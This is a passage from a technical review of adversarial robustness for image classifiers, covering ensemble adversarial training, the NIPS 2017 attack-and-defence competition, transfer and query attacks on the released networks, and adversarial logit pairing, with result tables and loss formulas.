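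The theorem therefore makes the intuition behind the method precise but gives little assurance in practice. It is useful only if the future attacker resembles the training attackers, and someone inventing a new attack has good reason to do something different. By 2020, newer transfer attacks had reduced the accuracy of the best ensemble-trained ImageNet model to 22%. Tramèr and colleagues did not estimate the discrepancy for their own networks. They thought stronger guarantees were out of reach for ImageNet at the time and turned to experiments.

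### Tests with held-out models

The experiments assume a black-box attacker who knows the network's architecture and the training method, including the architectures of the frozen models, but not the trained parameters. The attacker cannot send images to the network and observe its outputs. Tramèr and colleagues also gave the attacker the same training images as the defender.

They trained three networks. The first was an Inception v3 with two frozen sources: another Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet v2, from a different family of image classifiers. The second was also an Inception v3, with an Inception ResNet v2 added as a third frozen source. The third was an Inception ResNet v2 with frozen copies of Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2 as sources.

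They generated the attacks on three models that had supplied no training examples: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. They ran five attacks on each model and on all three together: Step-LL, Step-LL with a random first step, FGSM, iterated FGSM, and PGD with a loss computed from the logits. This gave 20 sets of adversarial examples, each made from 10,000 test images at a budget of 16. The last column of the table gives the highest error rate across the 20 sets.

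| Network and training | Unaltered images | White-box Step-LL | Worst black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two frozen sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three frozen sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
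| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two frozen sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

With three frozen source models, ensemble adversarial training reduced the worst black-box error of Inception v3 to 33.4%, from 40.8% with conventional one-step adversarial training. However, its error on unaltered images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. Compared with each network's error on unaltered images, the worst attack added 18.8 percentage points for the conventionally trained network and 9.2 for the ensemble-trained one. The worst black-box error of Inception ResNet v2 fell by a similar amount, from 34.5% to 27.0%, while its error on unaltered images rose by only 0.4 points.

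The gain is large compared with the sampling error, which is about one percentage point either way for 10,000 images. But the last column reports the error rate under the single most damaging attack. Counting an image as an error if any of the attacks fools the model, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, would give error rates at least as high and probably higher.

The choice of attacks also limits the result. FGSM was the strongest of the five. Iterated examples transferred badly, and attacking all three held-out models together did no more damage than attacking them separately. The worst case was a transferred one-step attack, so it was close to what the networks had seen in training. The held-out models were also closely related to the source models. The 101-layer ResNet v2 is a deeper version of the 50-layer one, and Inception v4 is the successor of Inception v3. The theorem's discrepancy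 between the training attackers and the test attackers may therefore have been small. Tramèr and colleagues obtained similar results with smaller budgets and with Inception ResNet v2 as the attacker's model, which widens the test a little. They did not claim white-box robustness, since many-step attacks on the networks' own gradients succeeded about as often as before.

### Separate sources or varied sources

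Ensemble adversarial training differs from ordinary one-step adversarial training in two ways, either of which could explain the improvement. Most of the adversarial examples come from models that the training cannot influence, and they come from several models instead of one.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to decoupling and conclude that extra variety brings a marginal benefit at best. Adding a third frozen source to Inception v3's training lowered the worst black-box error only from 34.0% to 33.4%, a difference within the sampling error. This comparison is suggestive, but the network with fewer sources already had two frozen models from different families. Comparing no frozen source with exactly one would be a cleaner test.

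Their MNIST experiments include such a test. They trained four architectures in three ways: with FGSM examples from the network itself, with one frozen model of the same architecture as an added source, and with three frozen models of different architectures as added sources. The table gives the error rate under the worst of 12 transfer attacks at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3.

| Architecture | No frozen source | One | Three |
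|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| B, convolutional with input dropout | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| C, convolutional with pooling | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| D, fully connected | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

In architectures A and C, a single frozen copy produced most or nearly all of the improvement, as the decoupling explanation predicts. Architecture B had little room to improve because input dropout had already prevented most of the masking. Architecture D, however, got worse with one frozen source and improved only with three. Decoupling seems to be the main benefit for the convolutional networks, but the variety of sources mattered in at least one case.

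Adding the third frozen source also raised Inception v3's error under white-box Step-LL from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the network itself supplying the adversarial examples for a quarter of the training batches instead of a third. Part of the rise may be a good sign, since a one-step attack should do more damage as gradient masking fades.

Measurements of the loss support this reading. In Inception v3, conventional adversarial training cut the ratio of the Step-LL loss to the many-step loss from 19% to 7%. Ensemble adversarial training raised it to 13% with two frozen source models and 18% with three. In Inception ResNet v2, the ratio was 17% after ordinary training, 8% after conventional adversarial training and 14% after ensemble adversarial training. After ensemble adversarial training, two gradient steps were also again more effective than a random step followed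 by a gradient step.

The recovery is incomplete, perhaps because the network being trained still supplied some of the examples, and on those batches training could still lower the loss by weakening the attack. For both networks trained with two frozen sources, the worst transferred examples still caused slightly more errors than white-box Step-LL, although this compares the worst of 20 attacks with a single attack. Only the network trained with three frozen sources showed the normal order, with white-box error well above black-box error.

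### The NIPS 2017 competition

Tramèr and colleagues chose the attacks in their own tests. In the same year, their method faced other people's attacks in a competition that Google Brain organised for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argue that independent teams should try to break a defence, since its inventors may not anticipate the attack that works. Kurakin and Goodfellow had both worked on ensemble adversarial training, and the competition included the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 as a baseline for other entries to beat.

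Teams submitted programs to one of three tracks: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. The organisers ran every attack on every image and then ran every defence on the results. They drew a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each batch of 100 images, and gave each program 500 seconds per batch. Attackers could not query the defences. A defence's official score was its average accuracy over all attacks, but the organisers later also computed its accuracy against the single attack that did it most harm. For a defence d, a set of attacks A and N images I_k with true labels y_k, the two scores are

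average = (1 / (|A|·N)) Σ over a in A, Σ over k of [ d(a(I_k)) = y_k ]

worst case = min over a in A of (1/N) Σ over k of [ d(a(I_k)) = y_k ]

where the square brackets equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

The ensemble-trained network came first of 70 submissions in the first development round. Tramèr and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95.3%, compared with 89.9% for the second-placed entry. The images were easier than ordinary ImageNet photographs. The organisers had collected new pictures, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand, which favours pictures that classifiers already get right. Without any attack, the network correctly classified 97.9% of these images, compared with about 80% of the usual ImageNet images.

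Tramèr and colleagues then released the network's parameters, so attackers could compute its gradients directly and other defenders could build on it, as most of the top defences in the final round did. That round had 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones, and used 5,000 images that the organisers had kept secret.

| Defence | Final rank | Average accuracy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
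| Denoising network (team TSAIL) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding before the released network (team iyswim) | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random changes to the image before the released network (Rafael Moraes) | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Released network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning team trained a separate network to estimate the adversarial noise in an image and subtract it before classification. This defence averaged 95.3%, coincidentally the same score as the first-round leader, but against one attack it classified only about 590 of the 5,000 images correctly. The averages overstated robustness because they included many weak attacks, particularly targeted ones, which rarely transferred. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked best, so the worst-case score is a better measure of robustness. The defence with the best worst-case score placed 24th overall,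 and even it failed on nearly half of the images against its strongest attack.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that defences built on their network did better in the worst case than the winner. But the released network alone scored 1.9% in its worst case, so the random transformations must have contributed a great deal to the better results. Attackers had the released network's parameters but, as Kurakin and colleagues explain for the second-placed entry, did not know about the random layers in front of it. The released network therefore faced something close to a white-box attack, while the defences built on it faced attackers who knew only part of the defence. It is impossible to tell from these scores how much of the 53.6% came from ensemble adversarial training and how much from the attackers' ignorance.

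The competition also gave an early sign that the 20 transfer attacks had been too weak a test. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, made adversarial examples against seven classifiers at once, including the released Inception ResNet v2, while slightly shifting and distorting the image at random. He then tried them on the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, which he had held out. Kurakin and colleagues report that, at a budget of 16, his examples fooled the network with two frozen sources 62.8% of the time and the one with three 58.1%. In the original tests, those networks' worst black-box error rates had been 34.0% and 33.4%.

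## Transfer and query attacks on ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues claimed robustness to black-box attacks, a term that covers attackers with very different access to a model. Some can only make adversarial examples on other models and hope that they transfer. Others can also send images to the model and see how it responds. An attacker may also obtain the parameters later, through a leak or because the owner publishes the model, and then becomes a white-box attacker. How well ensemble adversarial training protects a model depends heavily on which of these attackers it faces.

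### What the original claim covered

The claim covered only black-box attackers who cannot query the model. Tramèr and colleagues separately define an attacker who can query it, choosing each image based on earlier results and receiving the predicted class or, if the model outputs them, the scores.

Other papers define a black-box attacker differently. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), the attacker cannot query the model and does not know its architecture.

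Ensemble adversarial training gives almost no protection against an attacker who has the network's weights. Kannan and colleagues report a white-box accuracy of 1.3% on ImageNet under targeted attacks of at most ten steps, with a perturbation budget of up to 16. Ordinary one-step adversarial training scored 1.5%, and a network with no defence scored 0.7%. The ensemble-trained network's top-5 accuracy was only 6.5%. The released network similarly scored 1.9% against the most damaging attack in the NIPS competition.

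### A stronger source model

Kannan and colleagues also found a much more damaging transfer attack. They made adversarial examples on an ImageNet model they had trained with adversarial logit pairing, which includes training on multi-step attacks. The most effective examples, from an iterated attack towards a randomly chosen class, cut the black-box accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%.

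The network classified 75.8% of unaltered images correctly and 66.6% under the worst of the 20 original transfer attacks, a drop of about nine percentage points. The new attack reduced accuracy by nearly 29 points from the same baseline, and an untargeted version might have reduced it further.

Kannan and colleagues suggest that the attack worked because its source model had been trained on multi-step examples. They cite Mądry and colleagues, who found that examples made on adversarially trained models generally transferred better. A plausible reason is that such a source already resists changes that exploit its own peculiarities, so a successful attack has to alter features that other networks use too. One-step adversarial training, by contrast, makes the examples weaker because it masks the source's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues had tried attacking one ensemble-trained Inception v3 with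 examples made on the other, and the attack did not work.

The explanation is reasonable but untested. Kannan and colleagues had also trained a network on multi-step attacks without logit pairing, and using it as the source would have shown whether logit pairing contributed to the attack. They describe all the earlier attacks as coming from models with one- or two-step adversarial training, but one of the original sources, Inception v4, had no adversarial training. The error does not affect their argument, since none of the earlier sources had learned to resist multi-step attacks.

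"Adversarial Logit Pairing" concludes that attackers can break ensemble adversarial training in both the white-box and the black-box case, but this is too strong for the black-box case. The ensemble-trained network still had the highest black-box accuracy in the paper's comparison, at 47.1%, slightly ahead of the paper's own defence (46.7%) and well ahead of multi-step adversarial training alone (36.5%). The attack showed that the original figure was too high, but it did not change the method's ranking.

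### Making iterated examples transfer

The attack needed an unusual source model, and training at that scale took about six days on 53 GPUs. Other researchers later produced stronger attacks with ordinary pre-trained networks by changing how the attack computes its steps.

In the original tests, iterated attacks transferred badly. *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) describes this as overfitting. After several steps, the example depends on details of the source model's parameters and gets stuck at a poor local peak of the loss. FGSM overfits less, but it is a weaker attack on the source model. The newer methods try to keep the strength of iterated attacks without the overfitting.

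Yinpeng Dong and colleagues added momentum in 2018. Instead of following only the current gradient, the attack keeps a running total g of all the gradients so far:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total starts at zero, and the decay factor μ is usually 1. Dividing each gradient by ‖·‖₁, the sum of its absolute values, gives every step equal weight. If the scaled gradients for one pixel value in three successive steps are +3, +2 and −1, an ordinary iterated attack would lower the value at the third step, but an attack with momentum raises it again because the total is +4. Directions that persist over several steps therefore outweigh those that appear only once.

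Other methods alter the input or smooth the gradient so that the example depends less on exactly how the source model sees the picture:

- The diverse-input method randomly resizes and pads the image, typically at half of the steps, before computing the gradient. Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to a defence, the random resizing and padding that came second in the NIPS competition.
- The translation-invariant method, which Dong and colleagues published in 2019, blurs the gradient before taking its sign. Blurring approximates the average gradient over many slightly shifted copies of the image, without the cost of computing each one.
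- The scale-invariant method averages the loss over copies of the image with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4 and so on.

An attacker can also combine the logits or losses of several source models and follow the gradient of the result. A change that fools all of these models is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them.

### Success against the released networks

The three ensemble-trained networks that Tramèr and colleagues released became standard targets for this work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested many combinations of methods on them in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ten steps and a budget of 16. The table gives the percentage of images each target misclassified. "Transformations" means the diverse-input, translation-invariant and scale-invariant methods combined, and "four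 models" means Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-101, all with ordinary training.

| Attack | Source | Inception v3, two frozen sources | Inception v3, three frozen sources | Inception ResNet v2, two frozen sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Inception v3 | 14.5% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Momentum | ResNet-101 | 24.3% | 22.0% | 12.9% |
| Momentum and transformations | Inception v3 | 64.1% | 62.1% | 45.2% |
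| Momentum and transformations | Inception ResNet v2 | 76.0% | 71.5% | 70.2% |
| Momentum and transformations | ResNet-101 | 77.0% | 72.3% | 61.9% |
| Momentum and transformations | Four models | 91.3% | 90.1% | 86.6% |
| The same with two further refinements | Four models | 98.9% | 98.6% | 97.4% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the error rates of 27% to 34% in the original tests, which included the 20% to 24% of images that the networks got wrong without any attack. Wang and colleagues used only photographs that were already classified correctly.

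Momentum alone had a limited effect. Adding the transformations helped most, raising the success rate from 14.5% to 64.1% with Inception v3 as the source. Using four sources raised it above 86% for every target. One of the refinements in the last row samples gradients at points around the current image to correct the direction of each step. The other, which Wang and colleagues introduced, takes five exploratory steps of ten times the normal size, discards the resulting image and starts the real attack with the momentum from those steps.

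None of these attacks used the targets' parameters or outputs, so they fall within the scope of the original claim and contradict it, unlike the white-box results. They also defeated the best entries in the NIPS competition. With four source models, an attack combining momentum and transformations fooled the winning denoiser on 90.8% of images and the resizing-and-padding defence on 88.1%, and the strongest attack raised these figures to 98.9% and 98.1%.

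### How much a shared architecture helps

Each target in these tests has the same architecture as one of the source models. In *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier work for this practice. They find that models with similar architectures have similar gradients, so a shared architecture can make an attack look stronger than it would be for an attacker who had to guess the target's architecture.

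Wang and colleagues' results support this for only one target. With momentum and transformations, the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 was the best single source against its ensemble-trained counterpart (70.2%, compared with 61.9% from ResNet-101). But the ordinary Inception v3 was the worst of the four sources against both ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks. Those networks had trained on examples from a frozen Inception v3, which may have prepared them for this source. However, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 had also trained on examples from its own architecture, and using a source with that architecture still helped the attacker.

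Chen and colleagues set out to test the defence with entirely different architectures, using CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8. The attacks fooled ensemble-trained networks on at most 2.5% of images. Their table labels these figures as robust accuracy, but they treat the attacks with the highest figures as the strongest, so the figures must be success rates. The result looks encouraging for the defence, but the images were much smaller and the budget was half as large. Inception v3 was still among the four sources, so the test does not isolate the effect of architecture.

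Wang and colleagues also used the same four source models to attack two other adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-101 and a Swin-B, which is a more recent type of image classifier. The attacks succeeded on 25.7% to 30.9% of images against the ResNet-101 and on 20.6% to 25.2% against the Swin-B. The ResNet-101 shares its architecture with one of the source models, yet attacks that fooled the ensemble-trained networks almost every time mostly failed against it. How a network was trained evidently matters more here than whether the attacker has guessed its architecture.

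### Estimating gradients from answers

An attacker who can query a model does not need to rely on transfer. If the model returns its scores, the attacker can compute the loss for any image and estimate the gradient by finite differences. For pixel value i, this means raising and lowering the value by a small amount h and comparing the two losses:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a change to pixel value i alone. By repeating this for every pixel value, the attacker can estimate the whole gradient and use it in FGSM or PGD as if they knew the parameters.

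Estimating gradients from queries is difficult because it takes so many of them. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, so one complete gradient needs 536,406 queries and a ten-step attack needs more than five million. Attackers can reduce the number by changing all the pixel values at once in random directions and measuring how the loss changes, but the resulting estimate is noisier.

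Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, noting that an attacker with access to the scores could estimate a gradient and then use R+FGSM, which needs only one gradient. In the white-box setting, the ImageNet version of that attack fooled the ensemble-trained networks about as often as the conventional one-step network, whose error rate was 64.8%. A querying attacker with a good enough estimate should do nearly as well, and one who can estimate a gradient for each of ten steps should reduce accuracy to near the white-box figure of 1.3%. These are predictions from the white-box results, and Tramèr and colleagues left tests of query attacks to future work.

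They also noted that the attack does not apply if the model returns only a label. An attacker cannot estimate the gradient this way from labels alone, but can still use them to train a substitute model and transfer adversarial examples from it, as Nicolas Papernot and others demonstrated in 2017. The attacker can also start with an image that the target already misclassifies and move it gradually towards the original, checking the label at each step to keep it misclassified. Zhang and colleagues describe such attacks as needing enormous numbers of queries, because each answer gives so little information.

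### When a limited attacker is the realistic one

Tramèr and colleagues reply that they never claimed white-box robustness. They call it the stronger notion and the ideal, but regard black-box security as a more tractable goal for models in use. They add that an attacker may not be able to send queries to a model inside a larger system, such as a self-driving car. For such a system, an accuracy of 1.3% against an attacker who has the weights is a poor measure of the actual danger, as long as the weights stay secret.

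One test of a different kind of attack also favoured ensemble adversarial training. Chaowei Xiao and others trained networks to generate adversarial examples and found that the defence resisted them on MNIST and CIFAR-10, often better than training on iterated attacks did.

This is a fair answer to the white-box and query results, but not to the transfer attacks, which need neither weights nor queries. The defenders also cannot object that the attackers' source models had familiar architectures, because their own threat model allowed for that. Their remaining argument is that a real attacker may know less than the threat model allows, or may have different data.

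Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested this more limited attacker on a practical task, telling genuine pictures of faces from manipulated ones. They trained five types of detector on the FaceForensics++ dataset, and 20% of the training images were adversarial examples. In some training sets these were made on a detector of the same architecture, and in others they came from several architectures, much as in ensemble adversarial training. The attacks were FGSM, four-step PGD and FPBA, a method designed to fool deepfake detectors, all with a budget of 9. The table gives the average percentage of attacked images that the detectors misclassified.

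| Adversarial examples in training | Same dataset, same architecture | Same dataset, different architecture | Different dataset and architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks, own architecture | 1.1% | 20.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, all architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.0% |

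On familiar data, training on other models' examples worked very well. When the detectors trained on PGD alone, using examples from several architectures cut the success rate of attacks generated on a different architecture from 34.2% to 14.4%. When they trained on all three attacks, the rate fell from 20.1% to 6.2%. Variety among the sources therefore mattered much more than in the ImageNet experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, who found that it helped only marginally. The detectors performed about as well as before on unaltered images.

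However, the test favoured the defence. Serrano and colleagues crafted every test attack against an undefended detector, including those in the "same architecture" column, which they call white-box. No attacker used the defended detector's gradients. The detectors in the last row had also trained on examples from all the architectures and attacks they later faced. In another test, Serrano and colleagues trained detectors on examples from their own architecture and left out the attack used for testing. Attacks from other architectures then succeeded 39% to 40% of the time, compared with an average of 20.1% when training had included all three attacks.

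The protection disappeared on a second dataset, Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from a different face-swapping method. With the most varied training, attacks from other architectures succeeded 57.0% of the time, slightly more than with no adversarial training. The attackers' models and the defended detectors had all trained on FaceForensics++, so only the photographs had changed. Serrano and colleagues built on a 2025 study by Marchiori and colleagues, which they say also found significant gaps in adversarially trained models' robustness to transfer attacks.

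Some of the 57.0% error rate comes from ordinary mistakes, because the detectors were already much less reliable on the second dataset before any attack, so the experiment does not show how many errors the attacks caused. But with two possible answers, a detector that is wrong on 57% of attacked images does worse than random guessing, even against an attacker who has no access to its weights or outputs.

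## Logit pairing: the methods and the original claims

Ensemble adversarial training leaves a classifier almost defenceless against an attacker who has its weights. In their 2018 comparison, Kannan and colleagues reported that the best earlier white-box accuracy on ImageNet was 1.5%, from a network with one-step adversarial training. To improve on this, they first trained an ImageNet classifier on multi-step attacks, as Mądry and colleagues had done with small images. Nobody knew whether this would work on large photographs, a question Kannan and colleagues credit *Obfuscated Gradients* with raising. They then added a penalty on the classifier's logits, which made a much larger difference to their results than the multi-step training did.

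The paper proposes three such penalties. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalises differences between the logits of an image and those of its attacked copy. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen, unaltered images. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Only ALP needs adversarial examples during training, so it takes far more computation than the other two.

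### Pairing an image with its attacked copy

Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images. Kannan and colleagues instead filled half of each batch with unaltered images and half with attacked ones, a method they call mixed-minibatch PGD. Its objective adds the ordinary loss to the min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

ALP adds a further term. If x′ᵢ is the attacked copy of image xᵢ and f(x) is the list of logits that the network computes for x, the loss on a batch of m images and their copies is

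(1/m) Σᵢ [ ½ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + ½ L(θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ)‖² ]

The last term is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of logits, and λ sets its weight. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (Summers and Dinneen, 2019) gives the same loss with an adjustable weight in place of the two factors of one half. The extra term adds almost no computation, because mixed-minibatch training already computes both lists.

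Kannan and colleagues argue that adversarial training leaves out useful information. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until the network classifies it as a dog. Adversarial training uses the altered picture's correct label, "cat", but not its similarity to the original photograph.

Suppose the network's logits for the original photograph of a cat are 9 for cat, 5 for dog and 0 for truck, and its logits for the attacked copy are 9, 0 and 5. The cross-entropy is about 0.018 for both, so adversarial training has almost nothing left to correct. Yet the truck logit is now higher than the dog logit, which suggests that the attack has changed what the network detects in the picture. The pairing term is 0² + 5² + 5² = 50, so ALP would keep adjusting the network.

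Kannan and colleagues hypothesise that this pressure makes the logits depend on meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears, rather than on whatever the attack exploits. They compare it to distillation, in which one network learns from another's full set of outputs instead of from labels alone. In ALP, the same network produces both sets of outputs, and each serves as a target for the other.

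The argument is plausible, but the network can also reduce the pairing term without learning better features. Halving every logit cuts the term to a quarter, and Summers and Dinneen later attributed much of ALP's benefit to smaller logits. The network can also reduce the term by weakening the attack. The attack uses the network's own gradients to construct the adversarial copy, so if those gradients are misleading, the copy's logits will hardly differ from the original's. Tramèr and colleagues had described the same problem in adversarial training with one-step attacks. Multi-step attacks are harder to weaken this way, but the pairing term further rewards weakening them.

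Two versions of ALP appear in later work. Engstrom and colleagues write the loss without the cross-entropy on attacked images:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + λ · D( f(θ, x), f(θ, x + δ*) ) ]

Here D is a measure of distance and δ* is the change that the attack finds. In this version, the network learns about attacked images only through the pairing term. Mosbach and colleagues note that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend combining ALP with mixed-minibatch training, so a result for one version may not apply to the other.

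### Pairing and squeezing without attacks

Clean logit pairing divides a batch of unaltered images into random pairs, whatever their classes, and adds the squared difference between their logits to the ordinary loss:

mean of L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · mean over pairs (i, j) of ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖²

This penalty conflicts with classification, because the two images in a pair may belong to different classes, such as cat and truck. If the penalty fell to zero on every pair, all images would have the same logits and the network could not tell them apart. The cross-entropy loss prevents this, so training reaches a compromise in which the logits of different images are only as far apart as classification requires.

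Summers and Dinneen describe clean logit pairing as a baseline for ALP that worked surprisingly well and led Kannan and colleagues to try logit squeezing. Squeezing drops the pairs and penalises the logits directly:

mean of L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · mean of ‖f(xᵢ)‖²

The two penalties are closely related. If z and z′ are the logits of two images drawn independently, then

E‖z − z′‖² = 2 · ( E‖z‖² − ‖E z‖² )

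Clean logit pairing therefore penalises the spread of the logits around their average, while logit squeezing penalises their distance from zero. Neither penalty depends on how an attacker might change an image, so the argument about meaningful features does not explain why either should help.

In both methods, Kannan and colleagues also added Gaussian noise (small random changes drawn from a normal distribution) to the training images. They added none at test time, because *Obfuscated Gradients* had already broken defences that rely on test-time randomness.

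Clean logit pairing was attractive because it adds little computation to training. Unlike in multi-step adversarial training, the added computation does not depend on the number of attack steps, the size of the images or the depth of the network. It grows only with the number of logits, which is tiny by comparison. Kannan and colleagues hoped that defences needing less computation would be more widely used, since few developers have the resources to train for ten times as long.

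### Related methods

ALP resembles virtual adversarial training, which Takeru Miyato and others developed for datasets with few labels. Virtual adversarial training looks for the small change to an unlabelled image that alters the network's predicted probabilities most, then trains the network to make the two sets of probabilities agree. It measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

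KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Virtual adversarial training aims to improve accuracy on ordinary images, whereas adversarial logit pairing (ALP) aims at robustness. ALP also attacks the classification loss instead of searching for the greatest disagreement between predictions, and it compares logits instead of probabilities. On MNIST, Kannan and colleagues found that virtual adversarial training improved on the method of Mądry and colleagues, but that ALP did consistently better across several settings. ALP still did better when they swapped the two distributions in the divergence used by virtual adversarial training, which changes the divergence's value.

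Kannan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that the KL divergence provides little training signal when the network is very confident. In a two-class problem, for example, the logits might be 20 and 0 for the original image and 10 and 0 for the attacked copy. Both give the correct class a probability above 99.99%, so the divergence is below 0.001 in either direction, while the squared difference between the logits is 100. The second is that the divergence ignores any shift that affects all logits equally. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 produce exactly the same probabilities as 102, 101 and 100, but ALP penalises the difference. Kannan and colleagues do not test which reason matters, and neither reason is evidence that matching logits makes a network more robust.

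Label smoothing changes the training labels instead of the loss. With smoothing strength s and C classes, the target probability is 1 − s for the correct class and s/(C − 1) for each of the others. With ten classes and s = 0.1, the targets are 90% for the correct class and about 1.1% for each of the others. Like squeezing, this discourages large differences between logits, but it allows all the logits to be large as long as the resulting probabilities match the targets.

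Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions, so a blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% truck photograph has a target of 70% cat and 30% truck. Kannan and colleagues compared all three approaches on ImageNet with ResNet-101, using white-box PGD. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the true class is among the five with the highest logits.

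| Training | Accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Label smoothing | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 30.2% | 55.8% |

Neither mixup nor label smoothing trains on adversarial images, so the table does not isolate the effect of pairing. However, multi-step adversarial training without pairing scored only 3.9% on another network, Inception v3. Judging by the paper's own figures, pairing would account for most of ALP's lead.

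A year later, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which also penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked copy. For two classes labelled −1 and +1, the network computes a single score f(x), and its sign is the answer. TRADES solves

min over f of E[ φ(f(x) · y) + max over x′ of φ(f(x) · f(x′) / λ) ]

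where φ is a loss that falls as its argument grows and x′ is any permitted change to x. The first term is small if the score agrees with the label. The second is small if no permitted change moves the score to the other side of zero or close to it.

In TRADES, the attack searches for the change to the image that increases the penalty most, as in virtual adversarial training. In ALP, the attack is designed to cause a classification error, and the penalty is then applied to the resulting image. TRADES compares probabilities when there are many classes, as *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains, while ALP compares logits.

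Zhang, Xing and colleagues reported a white-box accuracy of about 57% for TRADES, in a setting where none of the defences reviewed in *Obfuscated Gradients* exceeded about 47%. TRADES proved more durable than logit pairing. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) calls TRADES a classical baseline and treats logit pairing as unreliable, but also finds that TRADES can overestimate robustness too.

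### Training and testing on ImageNet

For their main experiment, Kannan and colleagues trained Inception v3 on mixed batches of unaltered and attacked photographs. The run took six days on 53 Nvidia P100 processors, and they described it as adversarial training on an unprecedented scale.

Kannan and colleagues trained with targeted attacks, citing the advice on evaluation in *Obfuscated Gradients*. Engstrom and colleagues object that this advice does not extend to training, because the inner step of the min-max problem should find the change to the input that most increases the loss, rather than the one that best produces a chosen wrong class.

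The white-box tests also used targeted attacks, with a budget of 16 and at most ten steps. An attack that missed its chosen class but caused another mistake still lowered the reported accuracy, so the test was somewhat harder to pass than one that counted only successful targeted attacks. But Carlini and colleagues later recommended 100 to 1,000 steps for half this budget.

Kannan and colleagues also tested ALP on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of colour photographs of house numbers. On SVHN, they used a budget of 12 and ten steps of size 3. The table gives white-box accuracy.

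| Dataset | Multi-step adversarial training | With adversarial logit pairing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.2% | 96.4% |
| SVHN | 44.4% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 3.9% | 27.9% |

The paper became known for its ImageNet result. Kannan and colleagues called it a twentyfold improvement on earlier work. Accuracy under attack was 27.9%, almost 19 times the earlier 1.5%, and top-5 accuracy under attack was 55.4%. The improvement over their own adversarial training, about sevenfold, is a fairer measure of what pairing added. Engstrom and colleagues list the 1.5% under the method of Mądry and colleagues, but in the original comparison it belongs to one-step training.

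The network classified 72% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, moderately below the figure of about 78% for an ordinary Inception v3. Kannan and colleagues call this a slight dip.

Pairing cut the error rate under attack from 6.8% to 3.6% on MNIST. It improved accuracy under attack by only 2.5 percentage points on SVHN, but by 24 points on ImageNet, where adversarial training alone had barely worked. Pairing may be especially useful for complicated photographs, because labels describe so little of the picture. The ImageNet gain could also have come from a short targeted attack stopping too early, which is most likely on a large network. Longer attacks later reduced the accuracy of released ALP models to a few percent or less.

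Engstrom and colleagues learned from Kannan and colleagues that the published figures came from models not included in the official code release. Other researchers could therefore test the method and the released models, but not the exact network that produced the 27.9% figure.

### The black-box figures

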